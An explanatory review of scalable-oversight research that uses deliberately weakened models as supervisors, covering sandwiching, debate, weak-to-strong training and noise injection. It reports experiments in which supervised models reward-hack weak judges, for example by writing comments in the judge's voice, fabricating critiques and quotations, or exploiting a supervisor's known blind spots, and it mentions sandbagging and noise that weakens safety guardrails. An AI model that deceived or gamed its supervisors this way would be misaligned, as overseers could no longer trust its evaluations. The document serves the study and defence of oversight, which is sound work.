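# Deliberately weakened models as supervisors in scalable oversight research

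## Why researchers weaken a supervisor on purpose

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. After a language model's initial training, developers usually shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces what they rate highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out that this works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It stops working, for example, when an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, because no rater could confidently judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

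A supervisor is a person or model that labels, judges or criticises the work of another model, called the supervised model. The capability gap is the difference in their measured ability on a given task. As the gap grows, the supervisor's signal gets noisier and more expensive to obtain, but Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* treats systematic error as the hardest case. A student more intelligent than their teacher can learn to write answers that earn high marks but that the student knows are flawed. Similarly, if a supervised model can predict where the supervisor's reward departs from the true reward, training can teach it to exploit the difference.

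Researchers have proposed many remedies, but they are hard to test. If the supervisor can't tell whether the work is right, the researcher usually can't either, and so can't score the experiment.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which began with the example of asking GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, for health advice. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" such a model between people who are worse than it at the task and people who are better, and to look for ways to help the first group reproduce the second group's judgements. For example, people who cannot code would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers had. People who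 know very little economics or physics would do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields, and people who barely know French would do it for a model that translates between French and English. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a strict condition that neither the experts nor any data from them be used at any point in training.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it or to check the model's work. The model has most of the skills and knowledge the task needs but does not reliably apply them. In an inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then check the result, which is their only role.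 In an outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. The eventual aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, so that it can be used where no experts exist.

Their own experiment was a simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

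In that experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to read a QuALITY story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read properly. The time limit made non-experts of people who could otherwise have answered the questions. On each task, one of the five participants did much better unaided than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU where the others scored 57%, and 89% on QuALITY where the others scored 49%. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because the design needs supervisors who lack something the model can supply. It is hard to recruit people at a chosen level of ability, and easier to take able people and hold something back. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested doing this by giving people who could solve the task too little time, or by keeping relevant facts from them.

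### Replacing the human

In July 2022, Bowman asked on the AI Alignment Forum how much of this work could be done without human participants. Sandwiching with people is slow because researchers usually need several weeks to design and pilot a procedure. Participants then spend tens of minutes thinking hard about each question, and researchers need many answers to get meaningful averages. Bowman suggested replacing the non-expert with a second language model, constrained so that it cannot solve the task by itself, and called this artificial sandwiching. Once the basic set-up works, trying a new oversight method takes only the few hours that the models need to run. The choice of tasks is also slightly wider, since researchers can use any task that the constrained model fails, provided that the model can still make a real attempt at the human's part.

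One of Bowman's two examples was debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know much less than either, decides which side is right. Each debater gains by exposing faults in the other's case, so the judge sees considerations that it could not have found alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theoretical result about debate. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, even though the judge's computation is also limited to a polynomial amount. Real debaters do not play optimally and real judges make mistakes, so the practical value of debate has to be tested by experiment. In Bowman's version, a small dialogue model judges a debate between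 two more capable models over MMLU questions, with one debater told to defend a wrong answer. A better debate protocol should lead the judge to the right answer more often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still uses this kind of design, comparing the labels that a weaker judge gives to a stronger model's answers after a debate, after hearing a case with no critic to oppose it, and after seeing the answer alone.

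In the other example, a model that can read only a short stretch of text at once has to answer a question about a long document, with help from an assistant that can read much more. The prompt warns the short-context model that the assistant is not always consistent or trustworthy, so it has to cross-examine the assistant at length.

Weakened supervisors are useful for weeding out bad oversight methods quickly, but Bowman did not offer them as a substitute for work with people. Using them gives researchers no practice in running human studies or dealing with the kinds of misalignment that arise between people and models.

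### Why should the weak model not just defer?

Bowman's main worry was about goals. A human non-expert has to check a misaligned assistant because their goals differ, but it is much less clear that a small and a large version of the same dialogue model have different goals in any interesting sense. If they differ only in capability, the weak model's correct strategy is to ask the strong model to do the task and accept its answer without checking. If the strong model is right 85% of the time and the weak one 55%, this strategy scores 85%. A supervisor that checks the work scores higher only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. In an experiment that measures only accuracy, the top-scoring supervisor can therefore be one that never checks the work and would be helpless against a model trying to mislead it.

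The experimenter therefore has to introduce the misalignment deliberately. Debate already includes it, because one side tries to win with a false answer, but a researcher who relies on this can test only adversarial, zero-sum protocols. The warning in the short-context prompt is another attempt to introduce misalignment, but Bowman expected it to be brittle. He left open whether researchers can learn anything important without an explicit source of misalignment.

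One commenter replied that sandwiching is interesting because it is hard to get information about the goal from the human to the AI, even when the AI is well behaved. On this view, misalignment was not really what the experiment lacked. The debate example avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where everyone knows what counts as success. The commenter suggested instead giving the small model a clear goal in a hidden prompt, letting it interact with the large model, and seeing whether the large model, after some modification, ends up pursuing that goal. This considerably weakens the deference objection, because a supervisor with the only copy of the goal can't defer to another model about it. It also requires more of the weak model, which has to understand its goal well enough to convey it.

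Another commenter proposed a chess setup in which a weak player takes advice from a strong engine. The engine recommends a bad move with a set probability, perhaps one that only a strong player would recognize as bad, so researchers can adjust how misaligned it is. The commenter conceded that this setup might reduce the problem to learning from a noisy signal, and Bowman was not sure that such a problem would be distinctive to alignment.

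*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* goes further by building the conflict into training. The supervised model earns reward for a high score from a flawed supervisor and loses reward for a high score from a flawless reference supervisor, which gives it an incentive to find the flaws. The task is a simplified version of the game Codenames, in which the model gives a one-word clue to lead a guesser to the good words on the board and away from the bad ones. One of the supervisors is "negligent" and ignores two of the four bad words. With no added incentive to deceive, the model trained under this supervisor reached a true score of 2.78, while the supervisor's estimate was 4.22. With the incentive, the true score fell to 1.73, but the supervisor's estimate only fell to 4.00. When the experimenters added a critic model to point out bad words that the guesser might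 pick, so that the supervisor didn't have to look for them, the same incentive lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. The supervisors here are short computer programs with flaws that the experimenters wrote in, so they are very different from a language model with flaws of its own. But the experiment shows a model exploiting a supervisor's flaws, which an accuracy comparison between two cooperative models would miss.

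### Weak-to-strong training

Debate and similar methods try to improve the supervisor's signal. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI left the signal as it was and studied how much a strong model could learn from it. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* (2023) says the two approaches address the same problem and can be freely combined, so researchers can strengthen the supervisor and also try to make the supervised model generalise correctly from imperfect labels.

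In the weak-to-strong experiment, researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels, and fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers to get a ceiling for comparison. The large model might learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes. The researchers hope that it already represents the task well from its earlier training, so that the weak labels need only indicate which task is wanted.

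To express the result Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The PGR depends heavily on the supervisor. If another supervisor scores 70% and the large model trained on its labels also gets 72%, the PGR is 2/10 = 0.2, even though the final model is just as accurate. The smaller denominator also makes the PGR much more sensitive to sampling error in the scores. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it.

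With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap on standard language tasks. On reward modelling, where the model has to predict which of several replies people prefer, it usually recovered around 10%. On chess puzzles, strong models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. An extra training term that reinforced the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the two models was widest.

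Since those 2023 results, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) has reported that two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences, and that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days, reached 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it made no statistically significant difference. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, attributes this partly to a poor choice of how to question the model, but also observes that the discovered methods tend to exploit structure peculiar to the models and data used in the search. A method can work very well with one pair of weak supervisor and strong model and have no effect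 with another, which is a good reason to test methods with many supervisors.

### Why degrade a model when smaller ones exist?

The easy way to get a weak supervisor is to download a small model. Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base because the gap between them is substantial, the small model does better than chance on the tasks, and both are quick to train. But the two differ in size by a factor of eight, belong to different generations of the Qwen series, and only the small one has had dialogue training. If a method works with this pair and fails with another, it is hard to say which of these differences was responsible. Burns and colleagues had a more closely matched series of models, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and spanned seven orders of magnitude of computing power. Few other researchers have such a series for the model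 they want to study.

Researchers can make a weakened supervisor by deliberately reducing what a more capable model can do, so they need only one model. The original and the weakened copy share training data and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. Because both models receive a given text as the same sequence of units, researchers can directly compare the probabilities they assign to it. The experimenter also introduces every difference between the two, whereas a naturally weaker model, one that is smaller, older or less trained, differs in ways the experimenter does not control. However, a weakened copy may keep blind spots that an independent supervisor would not share.

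Deliberate weakening also lets researchers increase a supervisor's handicap gradually, by adding noise, using fewer bits per weight or tightening a limit on tokens. This report calls the size of the handicap the dose. Gradual control is useful because the outcome of oversight depends on the size of the ability gap between the supervisor and the system it supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) model oversight as a game between unequal players and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. A model's rating as a supervisor rises with its general ability only over a middle range. Below that range, the model is too incompetent at the task for some extra ability to help, and above it the task is saturated. They also study chains of oversight, in which each trusted model vets a stronger one that then becomes the next supervisor. At a general gap of 400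 points, where the usual Elo formula gives the weaker player about one win in eleven, they estimate the chance of success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. These rates fall further when the supervised systems are stronger.

An experiment at a single gap could easily land on a flat part of such a curve and suggest that ability makes no difference. Tracing the curve requires a series of supervisors of different abilities. Released models provide only the points that companies happened to train, whereas a researcher who weakens a model can choose the points by varying the dose. The dose does not measure ability, though, so the researcher still has to test the model at each dose. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* plots the mathematics score of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,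 against the amount of random noise in its weights, with a separate line for each random draw, and the lines differ. When a prompt had told the model to underperform, some draws of noise even raised its score.

### What the weakened supervisor must keep

Bowman and colleagues' description of the non-expert also serves as a specification for the supervisor, which should lack a particular skill or piece of knowledge but otherwise be a competent, willing participant. A language model in that role therefore has to meet four requirements.

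- It still understands the question. A judge that cannot work out what the debaters disagree about will do badly under every protocol, and its scores will not help anyone choose between them.
- It still follows instructions: it stays in its role, reads the whole exchange, asks questions where the protocol calls for them, and returns a verdict in a usable form. Otherwise formatting failures show up in the results as bad judgement.
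- It is trying to get the answer right. A supervisor that gives wrong answers on purpose can carry as much information as a good one. On a balanced two-way choice, a judge that is right 30% of the time becomes a judge that is right 70% of the time if one reverses its verdicts, and a capable supervised model may learn to do the same.
- It does better than chance on the task, so that its signal has something in it to learn from or amplify.

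What a weak supervisor must be able to do depends on its job. A model that labels examples for weak-to-strong training does not need to follow instructions, so a GPT-2-level classifier is enough, but a judge has to follow an argument. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model write critiques, which the strong model uses to revise its own answers. It argues that this is more tractable than labelling or judging because a critique only has to avoid being misleading, and does not have to settle the question.

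These requirements limit the gap between the weaker and the stronger model. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* noted in 2023 that models were only barely capable enough to take part in oversight protocols, so the weaker model had to be nearly as good as the stronger one. A degraded copy of a more capable model can lose more ability before it becomes unable to take part, which can allow a larger gap. This depends on which abilities the method of weakening removes first. If it destroys instruction-following before it affects the skill the experiment is about, the supervisor becomes useless while the gap is still small.

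## Withholding information, context or thinking time

The least invasive way to weaken a supervisor is to restrict what it can see or how long it can reason, without changing its weights. The model keeps its general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions, so it usually remains a competent participant. The experimenter can also lift the restriction and measure how well the same model does without it. But an oversight method may score well only because it happens to supply the specific thing that the restriction removed.

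### Hiding the text from the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues weakened a judge by hiding a story from it. The stories were science fiction, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used. Two language models read a story and debated a question about it for three rounds, each defending a different answer. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

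Without help, language-model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. They scored 54% after consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and 76% after a debate. When they could read the story, they scored 92.5%. Human judges scored 60% without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate.

These figures isolate the effect of hiding the story, which takes the judge from near-perfect accuracy to guessing and changes nothing else about it. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered about 60% of this accuracy gap. Khan and colleagues call this share the performance gap recovered (PGR), but its ceiling is the judge's own score when it can read the story, not the score of a separate, stronger model.

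The judge loses the facts of the story but keeps its reading and reasoning skills. Khan and colleagues removed parts of the debate to find out which ones made up for the missing story. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best when they saw quotations without arguments. So most of the benefit came from returning pieces of the missing text, and the arguments around them helped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. People who supervise advanced AI systems will often have no tool for verifying quotations.

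*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained to win on this task. Training consultants to be convincing produced no such gain.

Hiding a text from the judge is close to an all-or-nothing handicap, although researchers can soften it by letting debaters quote more. It also fails if the judge can answer from prior knowledge. For example, BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a language model may answer them correctly without seeing the articles. Researchers who use this method should therefore first measure the judge's score without the text. A score well above chance means that hiding the text handicaps the judge less than intended.

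### Why a skill gap gives different results

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps in tasks where no text is hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of different ability as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debaters and judges had the same information, so a judge's only possible disadvantage was weaker knowledge or reasoning. The ninth task combined text with images.

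When an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On tasks without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 somewhat (p = 0.037), made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B do worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, but this case reveals little about oversight because there is no capability gap between judge and debaters.

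An honest debater can help a judge who lacks a text by quoting the decisive sentence, which the judge can understand immediately. If the judge lacks a skill instead, the debater can point to the decisive error, but the judge needs some of the same skill to see that it is an error. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found this problem when they read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical mistake. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

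More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges on the hidden-article tasks. On the tasks with shared information, judge accuracy varied much less with the debater, possibly because the judge had its own view of the question and did not depend on the debaters for facts.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, both with and without an information gap between debaters and judge, which allows a more direct comparison. In one version, the debaters and the judge see only the question. In the other, the debaters also see an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which they can quote. However, the explanation also makes the questions much easier for the debaters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge's handicap.

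A skill gap can also be too wide for debate to help. Gemma 7B's results fit a later finding in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, that debate improves on consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of capability. A judge rarely runs into this limit when the text is hidden from it, because it can reason very well and still score no better than chance. Success with such a judge is good evidence about cases where the supervised model has read something its supervisor hasn't, such as a large codebase, but weak evidence about cases where the supervisor could read everything and still not understand it.

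### Showing only part of the material

Bowman's short-context judge, which can read only a stretch of a long document, has a milder form of the same handicap. Researchers can adjust the handicap very finely by changing the number of tokens the judge can see. They should apply the limit to the document alone, since a limit on the whole prompt could cut off the instructions or the start of a debate.

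Shortening the judge's view makes some questions much harder and leaves the rest unaffected. Suppose a story is 7,000 tokens long, the judge sees 2,000 of them, and the answer depends on one sentence that could be anywhere. The judge will see that sentence for about 29% of the questions and will have to guess on the rest. If it scores 92.5% when informed and 48% when not, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, its average will be about 61%. A naturally weaker model could also score 61%, but its errors would not be concentrated on one unseen part of the story. A supervised model that knows which part the judge cannot see can make up anything about it. Choosing the visible part at random for each question makes this harder.

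The Codenames experiments described earlier are a simple case of a supervisor with a known blind spot. The guesser is a fixed program that picks words in order of how close they are in meaning to the clue, and stops when it picks a bad one. The score is the number of good words it guesses. A flawless supervisor finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are closer, which gives the true score. The experimenters also wrote a negligent supervisor that skips some of the bad words, a lazy one that does not go through the good words properly, and a biased one that makes errors in the comparisons.

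They rewarded the supervised model according to this formula:

R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

Here R_o is the reward from the flawed supervisor, R_r is the reward from the flawless reference supervisor, and α sets the strength of the incentive to deceive. With α = 0.5, a clue that both supervisors score at 3 gets a reward of 3. A clue that the flawed supervisor scores at 3 and the reference supervisor scores at 1 gets 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the model gets a higher reward for clues that the flawed supervisor overrates.

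When the supervisor ignored one of the four bad words, an incentive of α = 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the supervisor's score by only about 0.05, so someone who saw only the supervisor's scores would hardly have noticed the problem. The experimenters then had the model list the words its clue was aimed at, so that the supervisor only had to check those. With this change, the incentive had no visible effect until the supervisor ignored two bad words, at which point α = 0.75 lowered the true score by about 0.3.

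Each oversight method either fully compensated for a flaw or did nothing about it. Listing the target words compensated for laziness, because the supervisor no longer had to search through the good words. Adding a critic compensated for negligence. Neither method helped with bias, because the supervisor still had to make the final comparison. These outcomes follow from how the experimenters wrote the programs, but they suggest a useful check for any oversight experiment, which is whether the method takes over the step of the supervisor's job that the handicap affects.

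### Training against a weaker judge

Limiting a judge's reasoning is harder to analyse because researchers don't know in advance which flaws it will produce. The most detailed evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model against a judge and then repeated the training with a weakened version of that judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model supplies the reward that human raters supply in RLHF. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well.

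The supervised model belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The task was competition mathematics similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The supervised model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

The experimenters compared three arrangements:

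- In A, the supervised model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- In AB, the same model also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides.
- In ABA, the solver also gets to answer the critic.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces noise in the reward but not systematic error, since a judge that an argument reliably fools will be wrong in all eight votes. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly and served as a ceiling.

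To track how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

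Accuracy alone would be misleading. For example, if 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of these and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, its accuracy is 75% and its MCC is about 0.38. If the judge later in training accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 29 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 70%, but its MCC falls to about 0.06 because its verdicts barely distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

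In arrangement A, reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. The solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, saying that its own solution was sound. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. No one had limited the judge's reasoning at this stage, but training the solver against the judge had a similar effect.

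With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for the ceiling. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report this as 45% of the performance gap recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This calculation uses the model trained without a critic as the floor. Burns and colleagues instead used the weak supervisor's own score, which here is the judge's 66.7%. By that measure, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and the version without a critic about 56%. These percentages are rough because the ceiling comes from a single training run. Stable accuracy matters more in practice, because without correct answers to check against, nobody would know when to stop training.

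Early versions of the critic wrote at great length, won almost every debate and made the solver's accuracy collapse, so the experimenters limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. The critic in the experiments also claimed in bold type and capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it to exploit unless something in the training prevents this.

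### Taking away the judge's reasoning

The experimenters then weakened the judge by disabling its hidden chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before replying, and by limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. They needed both restrictions because a judge with no hidden reasoning can still work through the problem in its reply, and the unrestricted judge had been writing replies of 3,000 words.

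The restriction was meant to make the judge unlikely to solve the problems on its own. This is a severe handicap when only the final answer counts. If the judge notices a flawed step, it still has to work out whether the answer is wrong, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. The weakened judge can read the solution, recall mathematical facts and return a verdict, but it can do almost no calculation.

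Reward hacking set in faster with the weakened judge. ABA was now clearly best, followed by AB and then A, both in how well the judge's MCC held up and in the solver's accuracy. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had shown no advantage, because one critique was enough to keep the judge's performance stable. With the weakened judge, AB was much less robust, and adding the rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level that AB had reached with the standard judge.

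The weakened judge's MCC under ABA started lower than the standard judge's under AB, but declined at about the same rate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level of MCC for maintaining accuracy, although a low MCC slows training. If they are right, researchers can't predict how a weakened supervisor will perform in training by testing its accuracy once beforehand.

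The rebuttal seems to have helped by supplying some of the reasoning that the judge could no longer do. In AB, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. In ABA, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in its short replies. But the solver's rebuttals also contained words in capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the extra round did not add only good arguments. Nothing in the exchange was guaranteed to be true, unlike the quotations in the QuALITY debates.

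The benefit of a rebuttal may also depend on whether the debaters are trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate without training the debaters and attributed most of the gain to the critic's first contribution. The DeepMind result combines a trained debater with a very weak judge, so it is unclear which of these makes the extra round useful.

The experimenters also prompted the solver to give convincing wrong answers and, in some runs, prompted the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. This addresses Bowman's worry that two cooperative models have no conflict for an oversight method to resolve. Even with the weakened judge and both roles prompted to mislead, the solver's accuracy rose during training to roughly the same peak as in debate without those prompts. The solver learned to ignore its prompt and solve the problems, but the critic kept fabricating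 errors and the judge's performance suffered. Prompting a model to mislead produces a mild form of misalignment, and the result might not hold for a model that had learned to mislead during training.

### How finely can researchers limit reasoning?

A token limit can in principle take any value, so reasoning is one of the easiest things to restrict gradually. The DeepMind experiment used only one setting, so it does not show how judging declines as the limit is lowered. It also removed the chain of thought and shortened the reply at the same time, so it does not show how much each change contributed to the decline.

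Limiting a judge's reasoning does not always make it less accurate. In the 2024 study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered immediately. Reasoning tended to reduce accuracy or make no significant difference. They suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. The judges were older models, and the debaters had not been trained to exploit them. Whether a limit on reasoning weakens a judge therefore depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it at each setting.

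Researchers can limit a judge's reasoning by cutting off its reply after a set number of tokens, but some replies will then end before the verdict and look like errors of judgement. Asking for brevity in the prompt avoids this, but the model may not obey exactly. It is safer to cap the reasoning, leave separate room for the verdict, and report how many replies contained no usable answer.

### Restricting the supervised model instead

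Researchers can also limit the reasoning of the supervised model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. Before training, the model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could tell most right answers from wrong ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited the model to 768 tokens of reasoning because the task left little room for improvement.

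A limit of this kind is useful because a judge has few mistakes to catch when the supervised model rarely makes any. But it creates room for improvement by weakening that model, which narrows the gap between it and the judge. It also makes gains harder to interpret. A model that improves under a tight limit may have become better at mathematics, or it may have learned to fit what it already knew into 768 tokens. Testing the model without the limit before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations.

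In the study by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind experimenters found that debate reduced reward hacking, but they used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all the model's weights. The token limit is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the difference. The DeepMind critic also fooled the judge until the experimenters limited the length of its critiques, so the two sets of results are more similar than they first appear.

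## Adding noise to activations or weights

Adding noise to a model's activations or weights disturbs the numbers it computes with. This can lower abilities such as skill at following an argument, which an experimenter cannot withhold directly in the way they can hide a text or shorten a judge's reasoning. The method needs a few lines of code and no training, and a single number sets the amount of noise. However, no published study appears to have used a language model weakened with noise as the supervisor in an oversight experiment. The methods come from research with other aims, so applying them to supervisors is an extrapolation.

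### Where the noise goes

A researcher can add noise to a model's activations or to its weights. Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of activations, and each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. The weights are the numbers, learned in training and then fixed, that determine what each layer computes.

For activation noise, the researcher attaches a small function called a hook to each layer, and the software runs it whenever data enter the layer. The hook draws a random number for every activation from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, adds it, and passes the result to the layer. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, write this as:

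A′_l = A_l + ε_l, where ε_l ~ N(0, σ²)

A_l stands for the activations at layer l, ε_l for the noise, and σ for the standard deviation of the noise, which sets its strength. The experiments used the same σ at every layer.

Additive weight noise follows the same pattern, with w for a weight:

w′ = w + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues added noise to models to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. They raised the noise level, σ, from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and did this five times, producing about 500 noised copies for each test. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent.

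Multiplicative weight noise changes each weight in proportion to its size:

w′ = w(1 + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes a weight of 0.5 by 0.05 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.001. Additive noise of 0.01 would change the first by about 2% and the second by about 100%. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used multiplicative noise at levels from 1.1 to 2.0. This is very strong noise, since even at σ = 1.1 the factor 1 + ε is negative about 18% of the time, which changes the weight's sign. But they added noise to only one layer at a time, and often to only some of its units.

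Adding noise to a single layer lets researchers choose which stage of processing to disturb. Noise in an early layer affects everything computed after it, although later layers may correct some of the damage. Noise just before the output mostly makes the choice of the next word more random, which doesn't imitate weak judgement well. Adding noise to every layer removes the need to choose a stage, but makes it harder to tell which abilities the supervisor has lost.

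Activation noise can also be limited to part of the text. A researcher could add it only to the tokens of a debate and not to the judge's instructions, which might help the judge stay in its role. Weight noise can't be limited this way because the model uses the same weights for every token.

For some experiments, Tice and colleagues added weight noise through LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. This made the models faster to run. The researchers matched the standard deviation to that of direct noise, but adapters of the size they used can change each matrix along only eight independent directions. Direct noise has no such limit, so the two methods could produce supervisors with different faults even when the standard deviations match.

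### Fresh noise or a fixed draw

Researchers usually add random noise to the weights once and keep the altered copy. If they also turn off random sampling of words, the copy should give the same verdict every time it sees the same input. Its mistakes also recur, because the altered weights tend to distort similar inputs in similar ways. For instance, the copy might consistently misjudge a particular kind of algebraic step. Generating the noise with a different random seed gives a copy with different faults.

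Each seed therefore produces one stable but odd supervisor, so an experiment with one seed is like a human study with one participant. Tice and colleagues used five seeds in their main tests, and Yang and colleagues used 50.

Shahani and Scheutz instead drew new activation noise at every forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. A verdict of 300 tokens involves about 300 passes, each with new noise at every layer, so the supervisor may accept a solution on one reading and reject it on the next. Averages can also vary between runs. Over twelve runs of Llama-3.1 8B with σ = 0.0095, the share of harmful replies ranged from 21% to 40%, compared with 1% in every run without noise.

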